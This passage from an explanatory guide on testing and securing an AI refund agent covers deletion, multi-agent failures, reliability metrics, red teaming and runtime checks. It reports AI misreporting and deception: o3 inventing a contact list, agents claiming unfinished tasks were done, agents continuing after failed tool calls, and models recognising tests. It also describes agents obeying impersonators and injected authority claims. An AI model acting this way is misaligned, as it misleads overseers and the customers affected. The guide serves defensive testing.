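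Chen and colleagues tested this with their random codes. When they deleted only the original text, the attacks recovered about 20% of the codes from summaries, roughly the same as with no deletion. Three other methods reduced the figure to zero: rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting the summary, and replacing the code with a redaction mark wherever it appeared. All three also recomputed the embeddings.

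The deletion tests used only 50 chat histories and searched for exact codes, which are easier to find than facts. Removing the word "hospital" would not help if the summary still says the customer was recovering from an operation. The tests also did not examine whether someone could recover information from embeddings or temporary copies.

The shop can make deletion manageable by giving every derived record the identifier of the email it came from. When someone requests deletion, the shop can then search for that identifier across notes, summaries, embeddings and logs. The shop may have to keep some logs to investigate incidents, but the scaffold can leave unnecessary personal details out of them. Information in a fine-tuned model's weights is much harder to remove, which is a good reason to keep personal details out of the training data.

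To test erasure before launch, a tester can invent a customer and email the agent from that customer's address, mentioning an unusual but meaningful detail such as a nickel allergy. Once the agent has saved and summarised the email, the tester asks for the customer's data to be erased. The tester then searches every data store for the detail, including paraphrases of it, and asks the agent about it from both the customer's address and a stranger's.

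## When agents work with other agents

The refund agent has worked alone so far. As the shop grows, it might split the job among three agents that read claims, check them against the refund policy and write replies. It may also have to deal with customers' own AI assistants claiming refunds for them. Some failures happen only when agents interact, so testing each agent alone won't reveal them.

### Common arrangements

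Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define such a system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They don't have to exchange messages, since a file that both can edit is enough. Three arrangements are common:

- Coordinator and subordinates: one agent divides a job, hands out the parts and collects the results. Some coding agents already start extra agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.
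- Peers: agents of equal standing discuss a case, check each other's work or vote. Three agents might each judge whether a photograph shows real damage.
- Agents of different organisations: each acts for its own principal, as when a customer's assistant disputes a late return with the shop's agent.

Agents can also connect with each other in ways nobody designed, as OpenAI's did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Planned coordination is still rare. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found that organisations often had several agents but seldom connected them.

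Extra agents make sense when parts of a job can run at the same time and someone can easily check the combined result, as in programming. Splitting up a job can also limit what each part can access, which is why the shop's reading model has no tools. Otherwise the benefit may be small. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues found that teams of agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks.

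Agents can also lose or garble information at each handoff. If that happens to 1% of claims at each handoff, three handoffs will affect about 3%, or 12 of the shop's 400 daily refunds. The extra agents would improve accuracy only if they prevented more than 12 other errors a day.

### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues collected traces, which are records of agents' messages and actions, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Six experts studied 150 traces and developed a list of 14 failure modes. Three annotators then labelled the same 15 traces to see whether they applied the list in the same way.

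The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.88. If they would agree on 50% of labels by chance, this means they actually agreed on 94%. A language model had an agreement of 0.77 with the human labels and then helped extend the labelling to 1,642 traces.

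| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent repeats a finished step or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent withholds information, fails to ask for what is missing, or acts against its own stated reasoning |
| Checking the result | About 24% | The team stops too early or accepts work without a proper check |

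A single agent can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning, so the shares don't show how many of these failures it would have avoided.

The attempted fixes helped, but not enough. ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, succeeded on 25.0% of tasks in one test. Better instructions raised this to 34.4%, and rearranging the agents raised it to 40.6%. Gains elsewhere were smaller or not statistically significant. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

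*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that the categories are less separate than they look. It matches three forecasting failures to the 14 modes. In the first, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In the second, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint, a failure that didn't clearly match any single mode.

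*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same poor communication does no harm.

According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most methods for finding the agent responsible for a failure rely on the traces and leave out which agents can communicate with which. The shop should therefore record each message's recipients as well as its text.

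### An error passed on as fact

Suppose the reading agent can't find a delivery date and fills in a likely one. The policy agent receives the date with no sign that it was a guess and rejects the claim as too late. The reply agent then tells the customer that she missed the deadline.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested a contact list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, they searched for more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

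Later agents are a poor safeguard against such errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team of agents with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If the shop can check only one handoff carefully, it should probably choose the first.

### A subordinate claiming authority it lacks

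Suppose the reply agent, which has no access to payments, writes to a payment agent, "The manager has approved $190 for this customer." The payment agent has access, so it makes the payment. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent making the request instead of a customer. The reply agent may have misread an email or been manipulated by an injection.

Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. They recommend narrowing permissions whenever one agent delegates to another, and checking authorisation again at each consequential action. In the shop, the payment code should check the clerk's own records for the approval and ignore any agent's claim about it.

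Genuine approval can also go out of date. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't undo the purchase by itself because the seller is another organisation.

### Checkers that share a blind spot

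Having several agents check the same work can look much safer than it is. Suppose three agents check every refund and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a bad refund is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

But suppose 2% of bad refunds get past all three agents, perhaps because they run the same model and it can't detect that a photograph of a cracked kettle is computer-generated. Each agent may still miss 5% overall, so testing them one at a time would show nothing unusual. Together they will still let through at least 2% of bad refunds, however many checkers with the same weakness are added.

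Models from different developers may share blind spots too. According to Reid and colleagues, Kim and others compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often both were wrong. The shop can measure how often its own checkers all fail together by giving them the same known bad claims and counting those that every checker accepts. If the true rate is 2%, a test of 100 bad claims has about an 87% chance of including at least one that they all accept.

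Discussion can make matters worse, because models tend to move towards the majority's answer. The shop should have each checker record its decision before it sees the others' decisions.

### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with six agents built on OpenClaw. Each had its own virtual machine, email account and stored memory, and could run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to people and to one another in two chat groups. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave them ordinary requests and tried to break them.

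The eleven main case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, and an attacker who impersonated an owner. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and one agent passed on libellous claims to others. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. In a team, the next agent could base its own work on such a report.

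Some attacks failed. For example, the agents refused to help fake an email. In one case they coordinated over a suspicious request, so contact between agents can sometimes help.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but not how often. One success was enough to demonstrate a weakness, and the agents had unusually wide powers, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the results are weaker evidence of what agents do on their own.

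### Across organisational boundaries

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their August 2026 study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but the study doesn't commit the government to any policy. They divide deployments into three tiers according to the rules that bind all the agents involved, because a company loses direct control over some risks as it moves from one tier to the next.

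| Tier | Example at the shop | New difficulty | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | The reading, policy and reply agents | Errors and false claims of authority pass between agents | The shop |
| Federated: several organisations accept shared rules | The shop's agent and the parcel company's agent, under a contract | Interests differ, and neither company can inspect the other's agent | Each company for its own agent, and the contract or platform for what passes between them |
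| Open: no shared rules bind the agents | The shop's agent and an unknown customer's assistant | The shop may not know who is behind the other agent or what it will do | The shop for its own agent, with voluntary standards and public infrastructure for the rest |

A company can easily misjudge its tier. A shop whose agent serves human customers enters the open tier as soon as a customer's AI assistant messages that agent, though the shop may still think it runs a single agent that deals only with people. Reid and colleagues recommend treating any unknown agent in the open tier as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems.

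Harm can also arise when no agent malfunctions. Suppose a popular website reports that the shop refunds kettles with scuffed boxes, and hundreds of assistants file claims that day for their owners. At $40 each, 625 refunds use up the $25,000 cap, and everyone else has to wait.

Agents sometimes benefit the companies that run them at other people's expense. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, which found that in markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit channel for communicating. A shop that monitors only its own losses wouldn't notice if its pricing agent had the same effect.

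The study by Reid and colleagues is more useful for working out who could apply a control than for choosing between controls. They based it on published research and conversations with companies, and left each organisation to weigh the options. Much of the evidence on negotiation and collusion between language-model agents comes from simulations.

### What the remedies leave open

Verified identities help prevent impersonation. Each agent can sign its messages with a key that only it can use. Like a supplier's signature on a component, an agent's signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. If o3 had signed its false claim about the contact list, the other agents would have known that o3 sent it but could still have believed it. Signatures are more useful after an incident, when the shop has to work out which agent introduced an error.

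Typed messages have fixed fields instead of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight but leaves out the departure airport. If the request is free text, the booking agent may assume the traveller is leaving from head office. With a typed message, it can see that the airport field is empty and ask.

A correctly completed form can still be misread. In another of their examples, a buyer's agent orders "coffee", quantity 18, for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. The two companies have to agree on units and date formats as well as field names.

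Models also sometimes fail to follow the format. *MASLab* (2025) reports that format errors caused about 53% of failures on one benchmark and 57% on another when a framework called AgentVerse was tested with a small, older model. Software can at least detect a badly formatted message and request it again, which it can't do with a plausible wrong date.

Independent evidence is the best remedy for a shared blind spot. The parcel company's record can confirm a delivery date without another model's opinion, provided the agents haven't all relied on that record already. Using models from several developers helps less. The AI Village agents came from different companies, and the false contact list still spread. Some questions, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked, have no independent record to check, so a clerk may have to ask for the kettle back.

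Spending and step limits must cover the whole team. If five payment agents each have their own hourly cap of $2,500, together they can pay out $12,500 an hour. A limit of ten messages per claim would stop two agents from querying each other all night. But when agents share a limit, one busy agent can use up the allowance and leave the others unable to work.

Shutting down the coordinator should also stop every agent it started, because those agents may otherwise keep working. Reid and colleagues recommend sending the shutdown signal to all of them and giving each a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive. The shop can stop only its own agents this way, so its contract with the parcel company should name someone there who can stop the company's agents. Stopping an agent doesn't recover money it has already sent.

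The shop can test the stop by giving a coordinator a job that needs several subordinates and shutting the coordinator down halfway through. Any test payment a subordinate then tries to make should fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. For example, a stop that works on every agent separately could still miss one that the coordinator started a second before the shutdown.

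## Testing the agent before release

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 100 old emails and it handles 90 correctly. The shop still doesn't know whether the agent would fail on the same ten emails tomorrow, whether any of the failures were dangerous, or what a determined fraudster could achieve. Each question needs a different test, and even a perfect result supports only a limited claim.

### How small errors add up

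If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The cracked kettle task, which takes three tool calls, would succeed about 97% of the time.

Steps often don't succeed or fail independently, so multiplying their success rates can give the wrong rate for whole tasks. Suppose the agent gets every step wrong for the 1% of customers who write in a language it can't read, and every step right for everyone else. Each step succeeds 99% of the time on average, and so do whole tasks, however long they are. Multiplying would underestimate the success rate for tasks with more than one step. It can also overestimate success, because an agent may make more mistakes late in a long task, when it works from a condensed history. The shop should therefore measure success on whole tasks.

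If the agent notices and corrects four out of five errors, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 82%. Kirgis (2025), in a talk on an analysis of 2,184 agent runs, reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Tasks with checkable answers may also be easier, so checking may not explain the whole difference. The refund agent can repeat a failed search, but it can't take back a payment or a message to a customer.

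### Succeeding every time

An average also hides how failures are spread across tasks. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Take two agents that both succeed on 90% of attempts:

- The even agent has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.
- The uneven agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or about 58%.

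The uneven agent is also easier to manage if the shop can tell the two kinds of task apart, because a clerk can then do the harder kind.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the usual formula, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This estimate is very rough for a single task. With eight successes in ten runs, the formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or about 2%, whereas an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a pass^8 of about 17%. The estimate becomes useful only when the tester averages it over many tasks.

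Recent models with similar averages can differ greatly on this measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, 20 times per model. The agent had to ask a simulated customer for missing facts, follow a written policy and change the right records. Software then checked the final database and rejected any run with missing or extra changes.

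| Model | Average success | Succeeded on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% of tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% of tasks |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest average on the retail tasks, 82.2%, so a shop that compared only those averages might choose it without noticing that it is less consistent.

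The most common failures involved tools. On average, in about 80% of failed runs, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent's change to a record went through but was wrong. Many of these runs ended without an error message, so the refund agent's tester should check the payment record instead of relying on the agent's reply.

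Some benchmarks report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5. The shop's refund agent pays on its first attempt, so pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is more relevant.

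### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating the same task tests only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial processes to identify four dimensions of reliability and define twelve metrics for agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

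| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that someone would have to edit to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
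| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures / accuracy without them, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields or changed formats |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
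| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success or 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which the agent broke a rule |

Outcome consistency measures agreement between repeated runs of a task, whatever the result. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 50.3% accuracy scores only 0.55. The metric therefore needs to be reported with accuracy. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, so older scores are not comparable with the corrected ones.

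Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. The later results on the tracker, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fit the same pattern, and neither of those two models was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The results differed by dimension:

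- Consistency: outcomes varied between runs even for the best models. Agents usually chose similar types of action but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Robustness: most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but some did much worse when the same instruction was worded differently.
- Predictability: newer models estimated their overall success rate better. They did not reliably get better at recognising which tasks they had failed. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scores 0.54 for discrimination, barely above the 0.5 it would get by guessing.
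- Safety: newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

The agent's stated confidence may not be a reliable way for the shop to choose which claims to send to a clerk. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of these metrics to five OpenAI coding agents, which succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. A rule that sent every low-confidence claim to a clerk could send most of the claims the agent had handled correctly.

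One objection is that better models will become reliable anyway, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives this some support, because its most accurate agent was also its most consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfect agents but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic work. Li's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 supports their point, because accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between the two models.

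The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster, so Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint. Even a separate safety score can hide serious failures, though. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and causes the worst possible harm in the other 1%. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99, which looks excellent, but an agent handling 1,000 emails a day would cause ten disasters a day. The shop should therefore also set a limit for each serious failure.

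### Testing for harm

Some safety tests give the agent an openly harmful request. AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether agents refuse tasks such as fraud. These tests matter for an agent with broad powers, but they are of little use for catching failures like the refund agent's heater case, where the customer makes a reasonable request and the agent overlooks a danger.

A tester can look for this failure by hiding hazards in ordinary tasks. The shop's software sends a clerk any email that mentions smoke, burning or injury, so the tester should describe the same danger in other words. Posing as a customer, the tester might write that the heater's plug has gone soft and brown and ask for a $60 refund. If the reading model selects "damaged" and the code pays the refund, the tester has found a gap in the word filter.

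The grader should examine the whole trajectory, as *AgentDoG* does, because a harmless final reply can follow an unsafe tool call. Qi and colleagues also recommend counting broken constraints as well as results. On Princeton's tracker, agents completed between 67% and 99% of tasks without breaking a rule. If the 99% figure applied to the shop, about ten emails a day would involve a violation.

#### Red teaming the whole system

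Red teaming means having people attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. They should attack a test copy with the same scaffold, permissions and payment code as the live one, because an attack on the model alone would miss faults in everything around it. The shop could organise the work like this:

1. Set goals from the failure table, such as sending money to the wrong card, obtaining another customer's address or getting a false promise into memory.
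2. Tell the testers how the system works. A real fraudster may learn this over time, so the defences shouldn't depend on secrecy.
3. Let the testers adapt their attacks to the agent's responses, and record every attempt and the hours spent.
4. For each success, find which control failed, repair it and try new variations. Repeating only the original email would show that the shop had blocked that email.

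Red teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't measure how often an agent fails. If testers find nothing in a week, the agent may still have weaknesses that other testers or more time would reveal. Two testers working separately can provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose each finds ten, and two are on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 2, or 50, of which they have found 18. This assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Some are harder, so the true total is probably higher.

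#### Breaking the tools on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately making parts of a system fail to see how the rest responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the idea of doing this to live systems back to Netflix, whose engineers tested the company's own service this way.

Results for agents depend heavily on which faults the tester chooses. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues found much larger losses in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). They took their mix of faults from problem reports in 1,774 public projects that provide tools through MCP, and injected these faults into 25 tasks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with six times as many parameters as another kept no larger share of its score.

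The two studies tested different things. About 91% of the faults in Iannillo's mix were permanent, so retrying would not help and some of the fall was unavoidable. The models were also two open ones from OpenAI that are much weaker than its best. More worryingly, over 90% of the runs still finished, usually with a worse answer. If the order database is broken, the refund agent should stop and report it, and it should fail the test if it guesses instead.

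To test for the double payment, the tester needs to interrupt the scaffold after the payment company has paid but before the confirmation arrives. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) did this with simulated support tickets and alerts. Each of three simple set-ups carried out the action twice in 117 of 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests. A set-up with full safeguards, including a lasting record of each action and a unique reference that the receiving system checked, never repeated the action.

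When Xu switched off the step that checks with the receiving system whether an action went through, there were no duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes the software could not tell whether the action had taken place. A unique reference number would stop the shop from paying for the same kettle twice, but the scaffold must also ask the payment company about the first attempt before it tells the customer anything. The full safeguards cut the number of actions the system could handle per second to about a seventh, which matters little at 400 refunds a day. The study is a preprint by one author and used a single computer and a test database, so the shop should repeat the test with its own payment company's test service.

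### How tests mislead

#### Faulty tasks and graders

A benchmark with a faulty answer key can mark correct work as wrong, which makes an agent look overconfident when it is right. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. With those tasks removed, accuracy rose for every model, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them.

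Errors can also come from the set-up. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher on it with a different scaffold, especially after people corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. A low score may therefore reflect the scaffold or the grader more than the model.

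#### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to grade an agent because people can't read thousands of trajectories. In 27 of 450 runs, Iannillo and colleagues' grading model gave the result a passable score even though the agent had not used its tools appropriately. In 17 of those 27 runs, the agent had called no tools.

Li and colleagues checked the judges they used to find unsupported statements by simulated customers. Two people reviewed 120 of the customers' statements. They largely agreed with the judges when the judges found a statement supported, but confirmed far fewer of the problems the judges flagged. The shop should plant known failures among good runs and count how many its judge finds. Where the result is in a database, ordinary code grades it better than a judge does.

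#### Answers the agent has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model has already seen the test questions or answers, or can look them up. Princeton's researchers found three routes in their own GAIA tests: the agent could open a file that contained the correct answer, file names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were available online. They have since removed the answers and names and blocked the sites. Kirgis describes an agent whose web search turned up the benchmark's page, where it found an answer.

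A private set of emails avoids most of this, provided nobody uses it to write the agent's instructions or train its model. If a team adjusts the instructions until the agent passes all 200 test emails, the agent may still fail on new ones, so the team should keep another set that it opens only for the final test.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the same kind of discrimination measure as in the table above. Both recognised tests more easily when the material involved an agent using tools. Newer models may well do better.

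A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but the possibility that it does change weakens any good result. AISI had the same concern about its simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra. The shop can reduce the clues by using real past emails with the personal details replaced, realistic prices and dates, and no file or account with "test" in its name. It can also compare results on old emails with results on invented ones. The payment limits apply whether or not the model treats a task as a test.

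### What a clean test can show

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent test cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the agent passes all n cases, the shop can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The refund agent reads 1,000 emails a day, so it could still fail about once a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To rule out more than one failure a year, or one in 365,000 emails, the shop would need about 1.1 million clean runs. These would take about two years if run one after another at a minute each. A single failure in the test raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs.

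The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agent will meet. If one email in 1,000 describes a dangerous product, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three. Even if the agent handles all three correctly, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on such emails. The shop should therefore test rare but serious cases separately. If it tests 300 different emails about dangerous products and finds no failures, the upper limit falls to 1%.

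Running an agent on the same email many times doesn't add new cases. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from differences between tasks. A test of 30 emails, each run 100 times, measures performance on those 30 precisely but gives little information about how the agent would handle a new one. The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between models. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.4 by 66.5% to 65.4%, but the standard errors were 1.9 and 1.6 percentage points, so the order could easily be different on another set of tasks.

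In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that aircraft need. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running at once would still need more than three centuries.

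Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways to reduce testing. Statistical models that extrapolate from the faults already found still need too much of it. Running several separately written programs and comparing their results helps only as much as their failures are independent, and showing independence at such low failure rates would also take too much testing. Having three agents check the same refund raises the same problem. The refund agent doesn't need to meet aviation's standard to handle a $38 kettle, but for dangerous products the shop needs evidence from the design as well as from tests.

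The 3/n limit assumes random trials, so it doesn't apply to attacks. Suppose one email in a million would make the agent disclose another customer's address. A random test of 3,000 emails has about a 0.3% chance of including one. But a fraudster keeps revising the text until it works, then sends it again, and from then on the failure rate depends on how often they write. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports high attack success rates against defences that had passed earlier tests.

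### A test plan for the refund agent

The shop should set its pass criteria before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance and keeping the metrics separate, so a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. It also recommends reporting recurring failures, their severity and how long the system took to return to a safe state.

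The numbers below are examples. A shop with more expensive goods might need stricter ones.

| Test | Cases | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 300 past emails, 10 runs each | At least 97% of runs correct, and at least 90% of emails correct on all 10 runs |
| Reworded claims | 100 claims in 5 versions each | The same decision on all 5 versions for at least 95 claims |
| Dangerous products | 300 different emails, many without obvious warning words | A clerk receives every one |
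| Tool failures | 100 runs each with slow payments, crashes after payment and missing order data | No double payments or guessed data, and a clerk receives every unresolved case |
| Payment limits | Every limit, with a program in place of the reading model that always gives the most harmful permitted answer | The code blocks every payment outside the limits |
| Privacy | 100 cases with tempting personal details, 10 runs each | No detail reaches the wrong recipient |
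| Red team | Two people working separately for five days | No goal still achievable after repairs |
| Automated judge | 50 known failures mixed with 50 good runs | The judge finds at least 48 failures, including every dangerous one |

Before any of these tests, someone should confirm that the test copy can't reach the live payment company or other outside systems. Where possible, software should compare the final payment and customer records with the expected ones, so that clerks read only the failures and a sample of the rest.

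An agent that fails a test needs to be repaired and then tested on new cases. Repeating the same test until the agent passes would defeat the purpose, because a faulty agent can pass by luck. For example, if an agent mishandles one in 300 emails about dangerous products, it has a 37% chance of handling about 300 such emails without an error and passing the test. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 75%.

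The shop should test again after any of these events:

- The supplier changes the model, or the shop changes the instructions, refund policy, memory or scaffold. All the tests apply, because a small change can affect behaviour elsewhere.
- A tool, its description or its data format changes. The tests for ordinary claims, tool failures and payment limits come first, followed by red teaming of whatever the tool can now reach.
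- The agent gets a new permission or a new kind of input. The tester covers the rows that this adds to the failure table.
- The live agent has a serious failure, or narrowly avoids one. The tester adds that case and several variations.
- Three months pass without any of the above. Customers, products and fraud all change, so the tester draws a new sample of recent emails.

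## What can be proved about an agent and what it costs

After 3,000 clean test runs, the refund agent could still fail about once a day. A proof can rule out a failure in every possible run, including untested ones, but only if someone states the failure precisely and the proof's assumptions are true. The more freely an agent may act, the harder it is to meet both conditions for the failures the shop cares about.

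If an agent follows a fixed program that reads a form, checks the order, and either pays or passes the case to a clerk, a programmer can list every path through it. If the agent can instead pick any of five tools at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences, not counting differences in what it might write in each call. Syed and colleagues add that agents meet situations their designers didn't anticipate. A proof can still cover every sequence if it concerns a limit that code checks at each step, such as the $200 cap, but it can't show that the agent will choose a sensible sequence.

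### The model, the software and the world

The shop might want to prove that its reading model never marks an intact kettle as damaged. Nobody can define "an email about an intact kettle" precisely enough for a proof. There are also too many possible emails to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different strings of 100 words. Proving something about all of them at once would require a simple structure that the cases share, and researchers have found little of that in models with billions of parameters. Existing proofs about neural networks mostly concern much smaller networks and narrow properties, for example that slight changes to a picture don't change the label the network gives it.

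The software around the model is much easier to reason about. The payment code may be only a few hundred lines long, and a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid" concerns numbers that the code handles directly. A proof about this code can cover any request the model might make, so it still holds if a fraudster takes control of the model or the supplier replaces it.

Effects in the world are even harder to prove. The claim "No customer keeps using a dangerous heater" depends on whether customers read their email and what they do next. To prove it, the shop would need an accurate mathematical description of its customers. Practical guarantees therefore mostly concern the software, and the shop has to judge how much it can infer from them about the world.

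### Checking each action before it happens

Runtime enforcement is the most common way to get such a guarantee. Ordinary code checks each action the model proposes against written rules and the record of earlier actions. For the cracked kettle, it works like this:

1. The model writes a tool call to pay $38 for the kettle order.
2. The scaffold holds the call and passes it to the checker, so nothing has reached the payment company yet.
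3. The checker looks up the price paid, earlier refunds and any clerk's approval in the shop's own records. It ignores anything the model has written about them.
4. It applies every rule and either allows the payment, blocks it or asks a clerk. If the rules disagree, blocking takes priority over asking, and asking over allowing.
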